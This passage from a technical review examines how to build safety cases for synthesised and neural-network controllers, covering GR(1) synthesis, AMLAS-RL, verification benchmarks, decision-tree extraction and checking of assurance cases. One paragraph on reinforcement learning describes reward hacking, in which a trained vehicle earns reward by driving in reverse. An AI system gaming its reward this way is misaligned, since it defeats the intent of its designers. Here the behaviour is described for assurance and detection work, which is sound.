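The trapping controller also satisfies the rule against welding near people. A verification tool would return "true" for both controllers, and a program would produce the same argument for each. Nobody would want the trapping controller, and Gleirscher and colleagues list an operator locked in a cage among the typical robot hazards. But the algorithm won't favour the patient controller unless the specification or the synthesis method makes it do so.

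An engineer who sees the problem can add a rule that the gate must stay unlocked while someone is inside. To find such problems systematically, she can check whether the specification is well-separated, meaning the controller cannot force the environment to break its assumptions. The check replaces the system's goals with an impossible one and tests whether a controller could still satisfy the specification. If one could, it must be able to force the environment to break its assumptions. The check has to include states that arise after the start, because the controller can trap the operator only once the operator has walked in.

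Maoz and Ringert studied this in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016). They found that specifications often fail the check, and developed a way to identify a minimal set of assumptions responsible. The gate example belongs to GR(1), a widely used class of formulas for which synthesis is comparatively fast.

*Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) changes the synthesis algorithm instead. The new algorithm accepts only controllers that always leave the environment able to fulfil its recurring assumptions, such as the operator coming out again. It would reject the trapping controller without an extra rule about the gate. The additional requirement makes the calculation more complicated, but its worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the ordinary algorithm's.

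An argument pattern for this kind of synthesis should therefore attach two goals to every assumption. The first is that the assumption holds in the real setting, which needs evidence from outside the synthesis. The second is that the controller never prevents the assumption from holding, which a well-separation check or an environmentally friendly algorithm can support. A pattern with only a GSN assumption node would include neither goal.

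### Language models as pattern fillers

All these programs need someone to link each placeholder to an element of the model. Language models could remove this step because they can read ordinary design documents and write the claims directly. Odu, Belle and colleagues tested this in *Automatic instantiation of assurance cases from patterns using large language models* (2025). They expressed the patterns as logical rules to make their structure explicit, and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to produce assurance cases that followed them.

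The models could produce cases that complied with a pattern, but they had difficulty with some of the relationships specific to each pattern, and their cases were not as good as those written by human experts. The researchers recommended a semi-automatic approach. Both models are now old, so the study is a poor guide to how often a current one would make such mistakes.

An ordinary program is a better choice than a language model, even a much better one, for copying a value from a machine-readable source. The program copies the value the same way every time, and a reviewer can check the link once instead of checking every filled node. In ENTRUST, for example, it would make little sense to have a language model retype the results from PRISM.

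A language model would be more useful for proposing the links, especially where the source is prose. It could also compare a detector's description with its condition and point out that the description mentions a light barrier while the condition uses a range finder. If an engineer approves the links and an ordinary program fills in the pattern, any mistake by the language model will be in a short list of links that the engineer has already read.

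Compliance with a pattern is also a limited measure of success, because an argument could comply fully even when the evidence does not support its goals. Examples are an argument for the trapping controller and one that supports "when required" with a proof of reachability. A useful test would include cases like these and count how often the language model leaves the unsupported goal undeveloped.

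## Controllers that are trained neural networks

A program can fill an argument pattern from a synthesis model because the model lists hazards, requirements and responses. A file of trained weights contains none of these, nor a derivation or proof. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that arguments built on deterministic traceability do not fully work for large networks, because nobody can interpret the networks' internal mechanisms in causal terms. Their paper is about generative AI, but a network that sets a throttle has the same problem on a smaller scale.

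Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, identify three sources of uncertainty about trained neural networks: the training data may not represent the conditions of use, the training algorithm searches partly at random and can leave errors even on inputs from the training data, and the network's response to new inputs is largely unpredictable.

Engineers can argue that a neural network controller is safe without interpreting its weights. They can base the argument on how they specified, trained and tested the network, on measurements or proofs of its behaviour, or on a readable controller that they extract from it.

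### An argument that follows the training process

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages and give an argument pattern for each:

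| Stage | Main products | What the argument has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, taken from the system's hazard analysis | The component meets them in its defined environment |
| Requirements | The same requirements in terms that engineers can measure on a model | The translation is valid |
| Data | Separate data for development, internal testing and verification | The data are sufficient |
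| Learning | The trained model, a log of design decisions, internal test results | The development was sufficient |
| Verification | Results from independent tests, formal verification or both | The model meets each requirement on inputs it was not developed with |
| Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | The component still meets its requirements inside the system |

Meaning is most easily lost at the requirements stage. In one of the guide's examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that every box it draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary. A network that draws no boxes would satisfy that requirement, so the safety case also needs one about missed pedestrians.

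AMLAS partly addresses Timperley's doubts about arguing from the development process, because its verification stage examines the finished network. The verifiers must work independently and keep their data from the developers, who might otherwise tune the network to those cases. A reviewer should probably give this stage much more weight than the log of design decisions.

The patterns also leave some difficult claims for others to support. The correctness of the component's safety requirements is an assumption that the safety case for the whole system has to support. The guide does not develop the claims that the test platform represents the real one and that a formal model represents the trained network. An engineer who follows every stage can therefore still have a gap like the one about the altimeter in the autothrottle case.

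### Plans in place of data sets

AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning, in which engineers collect examples labelled with the right answers. Many controllers are instead trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network's actions are scored with a numerical reward, usually in a simulator. There is no fixed data set to inspect, because the network's actions determine which states come next.

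Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted AMLAS to this situation and called the result AMLAS-RL. The data stage now produces three plans. The training plan includes the choice of simulator and how each training run starts and ends. The internal test plan is for the developers. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see.

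Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in eight unsafe zones. The network receives 48 range readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. The reward is for getting closer to the goal, with a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone and a large one for a collision. After training, the results were:

| Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | Independent random tests (500) | Independent tests starting near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
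|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle passes in general but fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and advise going back to the data stage. The verification plan was useful here because the developers had tested only random starts. But once the developers know about the difficult starts, those starts are no longer an independent test, so the verification team needs new ones.

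The test results are less conclusive than the verdicts suggest. With 1,000 runs, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true success rate between about 57% and 63%, so it does not show that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The 57.6% near the obstacle comes from only 250 runs, and a vehicle that meets the requirement could also have produced it. The second requirement sets a limit for each mission, but the test results are averages, as in the underwater vehicle's safety argument. Many missions could exceed 20 even with an average of 15.9.

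The model checking adds less than it appears to, because the verification team estimated the model's probabilities from another 5,000 runs of the same network in the same simulator. Close agreement is therefore unsurprising. The published formulas also contain an error. The value 2 is defined as a collision and 3 as reaching the goal, but the formula for the first requirement uses the value 2 with a probability of at least 0.6. Read literally, it requires the vehicle to crash in most missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the error is probably only in the text, but it illustrates why AMLAS requires a written justification for every translation into a formal property.

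Reinforcement learning can also produce reward hacking, in which the network earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. None of the three requirements would detect this. Imrie and colleagues suggest recording whole sequences of behaviour during integration, since a single action may look harmless.

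If problems remain, one suggestion is to add a shield, a component that overrides the network's action with a predefined safe one. This could simplify the safety argument considerably, because a shield can be ordinary software that engineers verify with the methods in earlier sections. A shield works only where a safe action exists. In the Schiphol crash, if a shield had detected the loss of speed only after the stall warning, the aircraft would have had very little height left in which to recover.

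### Separating the learned part from the control algorithm

Often only part of a controller is a neural network. An artificial pancreas, for example, measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose, predicts its future level and sets the insulin dose. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) offers an assurance case template for devices of this kind that use a learned model for the prediction and a separate algorithm to calculate the dose. The template uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part guarantees something on the assumption that the other part works correctly.

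```
Goal: The learning-enabled controller is safe and effective
├─ Goal: If the glucose predictions are accurate,
│        the dosing algorithm is safe and effective
└─ Goal: The learned prediction component is safe and effective
   ├─ Goal: Its development is sufficient
   └─ Goal: Its integration into the system is sufficient   (undeveloped)
```

The split lets specialists examine the dosing algorithm without understanding the network. The template also marks each place where the context depends on whether the device is for one patient or a population, because people differ in how strongly they respond to insulin.

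To gather evidence, Bagheri and colleagues trained a small network on simulated patients to predict glucose over the next 30 minutes from an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data. Its root mean squared error was 3.03 mg/dL, well below their limit of 12. They then used formal verification to check whether the network satisfied properties that follow from physiology, such as glucose rising after a large meal. The network violated every property as first specified.

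Some properties held after the ranges and thresholds were narrowed, but the margins were tiny. One property required the network to always predict a glucose level above 200 half an hour after a meal of a certain size. It held when every earlier reading was exactly 180, but failed when the readings could lie between 180 and 183. A larger network satisfied both versions but violated a property about insulin that the smaller one satisfied.

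The average error is low because 99.75% of the samples in the simulated data were in the normal range and only 0.11% were dangerously low. A network can have a low average error on such data while predicting badly in the states where a wrong dose does the most harm.

A safety case needs thresholds that come from medicine. Trying out thresholds until a property holds is a reasonable way to explore a network, but it produces weak evidence for a safety case. Bagheri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing thresholds requires physicians. They also consider the translation of the requirements justified because each one has a formal counterpart. However, the exercise requirement has none, for lack of data, and two different insulin requirements have the same formula.

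The template works only if the guarantee for the network is at least as strong as the assumption behind the dosing algorithm. "The predictions are accurate" is too vague to check. If the dosing algorithm is safe only when each prediction is within, say, 15 mg/dL, the network's branch has to show that each prediction is. An average error doesn't show this, and neither does a property with a three-point range. The two parts also influence each other. The training data came from patients whose insulin was set by a basic simulated controller, and a different dosing algorithm would lead to different glucose histories. This interaction belongs under the integration goal, which the paper leaves undeveloped.

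### How many tests are enough

Engineers can also measure how often the network fails. This requires an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine such a profile with tests of how the network responds to small changes in its inputs. Roughly, they estimate the share of inputs in each small region of the input space that cause failures, and weight it by how often inputs from that region occur in use.

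The weights can matter as much as the network. Suppose a throttle network gives a dangerous output in 1 of 100,000 cruise states and 1 of 100 approach states. If 1% of the states in use belong to an approach, the overall failure rate is:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

This is about 1 in 9,100. On short routes, where approaches might make up 5% of the states, the same network fails about 1 time in 2,000. A reliability claim is therefore incomplete without its operational profile. In GSN, the profile belongs in a context node, with a goal stating that the profile matches real use.

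The simplest calculation treats each test as a random draw from the profile. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a single test succeeds with probability 0.999, and n tests in a row all succeed with probability 0.999ⁿ. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The engineers need 2,995 tests without a failure. The number grows in proportion to the ambition of the claim:

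| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

If one test fails and the engineers accept it as part of the measured rate, they need about 4,740 tests in total to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. If they retrain the network to remove the failure, they have a new network and must start counting again.

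The 95% confidence level means that a network with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that this network has a 95% chance of being good enough. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that somebody recognises every failure. Successive throttle commands within one approach are closely related, so each test of a controller should be a whole approach. At five minutes each, 2,995 approaches take about 250 hours in real time. Simulators can run in parallel, but ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million would take about 250,000 hours of simulated flight, and the result would still depend on the simulator.

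The method of Dong and colleagues gets more information from each tested point by examining the region around it. It is designed for classifiers, whose outputs are right or wrong. A throttle setting that is slightly too low may be harmless once but dangerous if it persists for a minute, so a controller needs a definition of failure that covers a sequence of outputs.

### Proofs about the network in its loop

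A proof can cover every state in a range, including states that no test would reach. Verification tools usually compute a reachable set. They start with a box of possible states, calculate bounds on the network's output for the whole box, and then calculate bounds on where the vehicle could be when the network next acts. They repeat this for every control step. If the sets contain no unsafe states, the controller is safe from every starting point in the box.

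The tool deliberately makes the bounds too wide, because narrower bounds might miss a state the vehicle can reach. The excess accumulates from step to step, so the bounds may eventually include an unsafe state that the vehicle could never reach. The tool must then return "unknown", unless it finds an actual run that violates the requirement.

An annual friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, shows how far these tools have come. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmark systems, not all of which every tool attempted. These are some of the results:

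| Benchmark | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeping a safe distance for 5 seconds | Five layers of 20 neurons | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | Three hidden layers of 64 neurons | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes. A third could do so only for a much smaller starting box |
| Simple aeroplane staying within limits | Network trained to imitate another controller | Three tools found a violation |
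| Spacecraft keeping to a speed limit while docking | Two hidden layers of 256 neurons | No tool proved it |

None of the networks in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) documented the previous round. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since then, although one tool became much faster. A simple throttle controller could well be small enough. But size is only part of the difficulty. The docking controller has just over 500 neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to the nonlinear speed limit.

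The proofs also cover limited starting conditions and durations, which a table of ticks does not show. In the car benchmark, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second, and the proof covers only the first five seconds. A safety case would need many such proofs, and an argument that their starting ranges together cover the conditions of use. For a benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart, one tool's table lists a success, but the tool had cut each starting range to 40% of its specified width. A safety claim should therefore state the starting ranges its proof covers.

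The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark has a more serious problem. It requires the aircraft to stay clear of an intruder whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within the advice. Because some tools cannot handle all the choices, the rules let them assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst one. For one initial climb rate, two tools proved safety with the middle choice and found a violation with the worst. Someone who cited only the first result would be using a valid proof to support the false claim that the aircraft stays clear whatever the pilot chooses within the advice.

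Timing assumptions can also reverse a result. Three tools proved that a network brings a pendulum into its target range on time, but a fourth found a violation. The fourth tool models the network as acting continuously, while the benchmark's network acts every 0.05 seconds. The engineer has to establish which model matches the real controller before using either result.

Engineers can make proofs easier by the way they train a network. The competition includes two networks for the same navigation task, one trained in the ordinary way on single points and the other on whole sets of states. One tool needed 412 seconds for the first network and 2.3 seconds for the second, and another tool could complete the proof only for the second. A project that plans to rely on proofs should therefore choose between these methods before training begins.

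### Extracting rules from a network

Rather than verify the network, engineers can train a simpler controller to imitate it. VIPER is an early and influential method, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018 in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in an action:

1. The trained network controls the system, and the program records each state and the network's action.
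2. The program fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree takes control, which leads to states that the network may never have reached.
4. The program looks up what the network would have done in those states and adds the answers to the records.
5. It fits a new tree and repeats the process, then keeps the tree that performs best.

The third step is important because a small mistake by the tree can lead to a state for which it has no examples. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have serious consequences. Bastani and his co-authors extracted trees that performed as well as the original networks on several small tasks. They proved that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart.

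A decision tree that imitates a throttle-control network might first test whether the height is below 27 feet, then test the flap position. An engineer can read such a tree, and existing tools can verify it far more easily than a network. But because the tree only imitates the network, it shows what the network does in each state, not why. Whether the tests are meaningful to an expert depends on the inputs. One way to make them meaningful is to build the tree from predicates that experts supply.

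An argument about the decision tree applies to the network only under certain conditions. The simplest solution is to install the tree instead of the network. The network is then only a development tool, and its errors matter only if they reappear in the tree, where verification can find them.

If the network stays in the aircraft, somebody has to bound the difference between the two. Suppose that for every state x in the operating range:

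|network(x) − tree(x)| ≤ ε

If engineers can prove that the network's commands always stay within ε of the tree's, and that the aircraft remains safe when every command of the tree is wrong by up to ε, the safety proof covers the network as well. The first proof concerns a single output rather than a whole flight, and tools can analyse larger networks in isolation than in a control loop. But the bound has to hold everywhere in the range, so 99% agreement between the tree and the network in test states is not enough. At ten commands a second, 1% disagreement means one differing command every ten seconds on average, and the disagreements might all occur just before touchdown. For a controller that chooses between separate actions, the engineers would have to show that the network's action is also safe wherever it differs from the tree's.

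Kurd, Kelly and Austin, at the University of York, avoided this gap in work published from 2003 onwards. They proposed hybrid networks whose internal parts correspond to fuzzy rules. Engineers can put initial rules into the network, let training adjust them within fixed limits, and read the adjusted rules out again. Their GSN argument covers four main points: the network maps inputs to outputs safely, behaves predictably and repeatably, tolerates faulty inputs, and does not produce hazardous outputs. Because the rules describe the network itself, an argument about them does not need to bound the difference between the two. The approach requires this special kind of network, so engineers cannot apply it to an ordinary network that has already been trained.

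Readable rules help only if the people who need them can use them. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) makes this claim explicit with a pattern for arguing that the project has chosen a suitable method and format of explanation for a particular audience, time and setting. A decision tree with 300 branches might help an engineer investigating an accident but be useless to a pilot during an approach.

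Such a claim needs evidence from people. Hawkins and colleagues mention a retinal diagnosis system that draws a map of the eye as an intermediate step, and suggest showing clinicians the maps without the diagnosis to test whether they can interpret them. A comparable test for a throttle tree would be to give engineers the tree and a set of new flight states, then ask them to predict the command for each state and identify the states where that command would be dangerous.

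## Choosing the vocabulary and goals of the domain representation

The domain representation is the vocabulary, rules and goals a project uses to state a controller and its argument. Someone chooses these long before a program generates an argument, and the vocabulary largely determines whether an engineer can read a rule or a decision tree. Timperley notes that the choice of representation directly affects the value of the generated safety cases.

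For a generated argument to deal properly with a concern, the representation needs a word for the concern, a rule that connects the word to a goal, and a goal that makes the program use the rule. His throttle controller has a gap of each kind:

- Airspeed has no word. The domain theory mentions the throttle, the climb, the height to go, the altitude and the parking brake, so the program cannot express "too slow".
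- Altitude has a word, but no rule connects it to lowering the throttle. The program uses it only to identify the state of the flight.
- The ability to climb is not a goal. The safety domain theory attaches a sentence about climbing to every reduction, but the program never has to prove it.

An author can attach another sentence by hand, for example about airspeed. The sentence would appear in the diagram, but nothing in the derivation would support it.

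Proofs have the same limit: the formulas for the spacecraft navigation software had no term for a signal's accuracy.

### Two goals for one throttle

Because the program works backwards from the goal, the goal determines which readings can appear in the argument. From `reduce(throttle,N)`, it reaches only the throttle setting, the climb and the height to go. An engineer who wants to keep enough thrust to climb would start from the physics. In a steady climb, roughly:

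climb rate = (thrust − drag) × airspeed / weight

She could replace the goal with `lowest(throttle,N)`, meaning "N is the lowest setting that leaves enough thrust to climb at the required rate". This invented goal still names a control and its new value, which is what Algorithm 1 needs from a goal to write a fuzzy rule. But the program can now prove the goal only with figures for thrust, drag, airspeed and weight, and each figure gives the argument another node:

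| Possible safety claim | From `reduce(throttle,N)` | From `lowest(throttle,N)` |
|---|---|---|
| The height to go is right | Within reach | Within reach if it sets the required climb rate |
| The airspeed reading is right | No node | Within reach |
| The aircraft is no heavier than assumed | No node | Within reach |
| The drag figure allows for flaps and landing gear | No node | Within reach |
| Power returns quickly enough after a reduction | No node | Only if the rules include the engine's response time |
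| The aircraft does not fly too fast | No node | No node, because no rule sets a maximum speed |

The second goal also turns the claim about climbing into a condition. If the program cannot prove that a setting leaves enough thrust, it produces no rule.

Near the ground, however, `lowest(throttle,N)` is the wrong goal. An autothrottle has to cut the thrust to idle in the flare, when the aircraft should not climb. The representation therefore needs a term for the flight phase, and the controller needs a height reading to recognise it. A fault like the one at Schiphol could still give the controller a wrong height, but the tree would contain a node for the height reading, where an engineer can ask for evidence about the altimeter.

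Adding readings for airspeed and weight makes the representation much larger. With seven words for each reading, the number of combinations rises from 343 to 16,807.

### The same word over a different range

Timperley spaces his fuzzy sets evenly over the range of each reading. If there are n sets, the distance m between neighbouring centres is:

m = (max − min) / (n − 1)

The first centre is at the minimum and the last at the maximum. Each set in between is a triangle. Its membership rises from 0 at a, the centre of the set below, to 1 at its own centre k, and falls to 0 again at b, the centre of the set above:

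- μ(x) = (x − a) / (k − a) for a < x ≤ k
- μ(x) = (b − x) / (b − k) for k < x < b
- μ(x) = 0 everywhere else

The two outermost sets keep a membership of 1 beyond the ends of the range, and the vocabulary has no word for an impossible reading, so such readings get ordinary words. For example, on a height scale that starts at 0, an altimeter reading of −8 feet belongs fully to the lowest set.

His thesis illustrates the spacing with five sets, first over a range of 0 to 100 and then over −50 to 120. A reading of 60 fares differently in the two:

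| | Range 0 to 100 | Range −50 to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between centres | 100 / 4 = 25 | 170 / 4 = 42.5 |
| Centres | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | −50, −7.5, 35, 77.5, 120 |
| Membership of 60 in set 3 | (75 − 60) / 25 = 0.60 | (77.5 − 60) / 42.5 ≈ 0.41 |
| Membership of 60 in set 4 | (60 − 50) / 25 = 0.40 | (60 − 35) / 42.5 ≈ 0.59 |
| Word passed to the rule generator | Set 3 | Set 4 |

The rule generator receives only the word with the highest membership. A control rule for set 3 applies most strongly at a reading of 50 over the first range and at 35 over the second. The wording of the rule and its safety case is the same for both ranges, although the physical condition has changed.

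Timperley wanted this rescaling. If engineers modify an aircraft so that it can fly higher, a rule about "high altitude" should arguably move up with it. That is reasonable for terms that describe the aircraft's capabilities, but heights measured from the ground, such as a flare height of 27 feet, should stay fixed. He accepts that a large change could make a rule apply in states its author never intended, and suggests settling the sets before generating any rules.

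Faulty readings can also stretch a range. To limit their effect, he sets the maximum to the average of a buffer of high readings. In his example, a ten-place buffer for the throttle holds one faulty reading of 1,000 and nine correct readings of 100, which gives a maximum of 190. With five sets from 0 to 190, the middle set is centred at 95, so full throttle (100) belongs to it to degree 0.89 until a new reading pushes the faulty one out.

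Rescaling also affects comparisons. The throttle strategy can compare a climb rate in feet per minute with a height in feet only because the program compares the words assigned to the readings. Suppose both readings have seven words over a range of 0 to 1,200. A climb of 600 feet per minute and a height to go of 600 feet are both "medium", so they match and the program derives a reduction. If the range for the climb grows to 3,600, the same climb becomes "tiny" and the program derives no reduction. "The climb matches the height to go" therefore has no definite meaning unless the safety case gives both ranges in numbers, preferably in a context node.

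### How many words, and where to put the boundaries

Timperley cites five to nine sets as a sensible upper limit. The number of words affects both how precisely the controller can recognise a state and how many rules somebody has to argue for. This is the effect for a height to go between 0 and 2,000 feet, if all three readings have the same number of words:

| Words per reading | Distance between centres | Height to go that still counts as "none" | Combinations of readings | Combinations with a reduction rule |
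|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 feet | Up to 250 feet | 125 | 60 |
| 7 | 333 feet | Up to 167 feet | 343 | 168 |
| 9 | 250 feet | Up to 125 feet | 729 | 360 |
| 21 | 100 feet | Up to 50 feet | 9,261 | 4,620 |

The last column follows from the strategy. The throttle can have any word except the lowest, which gives n − 1 choices. The word for the height to go must not be higher than the word for the climb, which gives n(n + 1)/2 pairs.

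If the vocabulary has seven words, an aircraft 160 feet below its checkpoint counts as having arrived. That may be acceptable when the goal is to save energy on a clear day, but not when the goal is to stay above a ridge. More words would reduce the error without adding any new concerns. All 4,620 rules would come from the same two strategies, and their safety cases would mostly repeat one another.

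An engineer can avoid the repetition by arguing about the two strategies instead, but this makes the claims vague. For example, "Reducing the throttle is safe" covers both easing the power slightly and shutting it off. General entries can also match actions that their text doesn't describe. The entry for `reduce(I,X)` in Timperley's safety domain theory matches any control, because `I` is a variable, but its text is about the throttle. A rule that reduced pitch would therefore receive a claim about thrust.

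It seems best to separate rules only where the safety argument changes. In 28 of the 168 states, the throttle is at "tiny", so any reduction shuts off the power. Those states need a claim about restoring power in time. The other 140 can share an argument, provided the engineer has made sure that the rules for those states leave some power on.

Equal spacing causes problems when the system is not linear. In Timperley's example of turning, a smaller change in turn rate may be appropriate at high speed, where an evenly spaced scale could command too large a change. The boundaries can also fall in the wrong place for the safety argument. Suppose five words describe airspeed between 0 and 200 knots, and the middle word, "medium", covers 75 to 125 knots. If the aircraft stalls at 110 knots, "medium" includes both stalled and normal flight, so no useful claim about stalling can hold for the whole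 word. Adding more evenly spaced words narrows the ambiguous band, but a boundary would match the stall speed only by chance.

Deliberately placing the boundary at 110 knots would be better, but stall speed rises with weight and in a turn, so the engineer needs a test that compares the airspeed with the stall speed for the current conditions. That test is a formula over several readings, which a list of sizes from "none" to "full" cannot express.

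### Letting experts supply the tests

A synthesis tool often outputs a controller as a huge lookup table that lists the permitted actions for every state. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that turns such a table into a decision tree. The tree fits the table exactly, unlike the trees that imitate a neural network, so guarantees proved for the table also hold for the tree.

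One example is a heating controller for ten rooms with heaters in only two. Its table covers 26,244 states, and a standard tree that keeps every permitted action has 8,648 decision nodes. Determinisation shrinks the tree by keeping only one permitted action per state. dtControl favours the action that occurs most often among the states being divided, which leaves three decision nodes. The result is in effect two thermostats. One heater is on when the second room is at or below 20.625 degrees, and the other is on when the fifth room is.

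The boundaries here follow the controller's decisions rather than an even grid. For a cart that balances a pole, the same method merged 271 states into six regions. The heating tree also simplifies the safety argument, because the controller depends on two temperature sensors instead of ten. Ashok and colleagues suggest installing only those two. But the claim that the other eight rooms stay within their limits would then rest entirely on the thermal model, and no sensor would reveal a window left open in one of them.

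Vocabulary became part of the method a year later, when Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, let experts supply predicates, the true-or-false tests at the nodes of the tree. Their main example is a cruise control that must never hit the car in front, but should stay close to it. The expert starts from the equation for the distance between the cars after t seconds:

new distance = d + (v_f − v_o) × t + 0.5 × (a_f − a_o) × t²

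Here d is the present distance, v is speed and a is acceleration, while f marks the front car and o our own. The model allows accelerations of −2, 0 and 2, so in the worst case the front car brakes at −2 throughout. The expert calculates the distance that remains if our car accelerates for one time step and then brakes until both cars reach their minimum speed. If the distance stays above the safety threshold, accelerating is safe. A similar calculation determines whether keeping the present speed is safe. If it isn't, the car has to brake. A few more nodes deal with the minimum and maximum speeds.

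| Form of the cruise controller | Size | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | About 300,000 lines | All |
| Binary decision diagram (a compact graph of yes-or-no tests on single bits) | 1,448 nodes | All |
| Decision tree with standard tests | 987 nodes | All |
| Decision tree with expert predicates | 11 nodes | All |
| Determinised tree without expert predicates | 3 nodes | Only braking, until the minimum speed |

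The smallest tree is safe but nearly useless, because it never directs the car to keep up. Determinisation can even violate a requirement to eventually reach some state, if the action it keeps leaves the system in its current state. The expert predicates make the tree about 90 times smaller than the standard one without removing any permitted action. This reduction is evidence from one case, because the size tables for the other models report tests of different features. Even with the new version's determinisation, the tree for a truck with a trailer had 31,499 nodes.

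For a safety case, the greater benefit is probably that each predicate can become a claim that a reviewer can challenge. A reviewer who reads "Even if the front car brakes fully, accelerating for one more step is safe" may ask whether the front car really never brakes harder than 2. If the unit is metres per second squared, real cars brake several times harder in an emergency. The same assumption underlies the tree with 987 nodes, but there it is spread over hundreds of numerical thresholds.

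An expert who doesn't know the exact formula can enter a template such as d + (v_o − v_f) × c₀ > c₁, and the program fits the unknown constants or tries the values she lists. She can also set priorities, for example by having the program use a complicated test only if it separates the actions at least twice as well as a simple one. Categories such as flight modes get their own kind of test, because numbering them 0, 1 and 2 would create a meaningless order.

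Neither paper tested whether people understand the smaller trees better. Their experiments measure size, and their evidence for better understanding consists of examples. Both report that a readable tree exposed a bug in the cruise-control model. In the earlier paper, the car braked even when the car in front was far away. A determinised tree could do this even if the model had no bug, because braking is always safe in the model. An odd branch is therefore a good reason to check the model, but it doesn't prove there is a fault.

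The number of nodes also does not measure how hard each node is to read. Almost anyone can understand three comparisons of a temperature with a number, but the 11 nodes of the cruise controller include long expressions that a reader can judge only by working through the equation of motion. An engineer who knows the equation may find these expressions much clearer than hundreds of simple thresholds, but a certifier who does not know it may disagree.

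### Checking the terms of the safety case

A machine can check the words of a safety case only if they have a fixed form. CLARISSA, the tool suite described in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, has authors break every claim into an object, a property and an environment. For the open-source drone autopilot ArduCopter, the top claim has the object "ArduCopter software", the property "fit for purpose" and the environment "intended environment". A plug-in turns the whole case into a logic program, and the reasoning system s(CASP) searches it for several kinds of error:

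| Error | Example | What a person has to supply first |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A system "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" | A rule that the two properties conflict |
| Inadequate support | A claim of conformance with aviation test requirements lacks evidence of structural coverage | The list of properties that the claim needs |
| Incompleteness | The security assessment is the only one not marked as complete | The list of assessments |
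| Misapplied template | A reused argument lacks a property or piece of evidence that its template requires | The template and the types of its placeholders |
| Clashing templates | One template is for software of assurance level C, another for the stricter level A | A rule that the two do not belong together |
| Unresolved doubt | An objection to the top claim has no answer | The objection |

When a check fails, s(CASP) produces a chain of reasons, which is far more useful to an author than a bare "no". As the last column shows, it can detect an omission only if somebody has written a rule that covers it. The paper's opening example is an argument that a student is a safe driver, meant to persuade a father to let his son travel with the student, and it omits the condition of the car. Detecting this omission would require a rule that a safe journey needs a roadworthy car, and a person who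 thought of that rule would probably have included the claim. Such rules are most valuable when a project reuses them, because later authors benefit from what earlier ones noticed.

The three-part form could help catch terms whose scale has changed. If a claim's environment included "throttle range 0 to 100" but its evidence came from a range of 0 to 190, a consistency rule could report the mismatch. This works only if everyone uses the same name for the same thing. Timperley's climb reading also appears as "energy" and `total_energy_fpm`, and a program would treat these as three different objects unless someone declared them equal.

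The developers of CLARISSA report positive feedback from authors and evaluators in avionics and nuclear projects, but they do not say how many errors it caught. Entering objects, properties and environments by hand is tedious, so they added language models to extract them from the text. In 2024 they described this support as limited. Newer models should do better, but an engineer still needs to approve the extracted terms, because a check can pass when a wrong name leaves it with nothing to compare.

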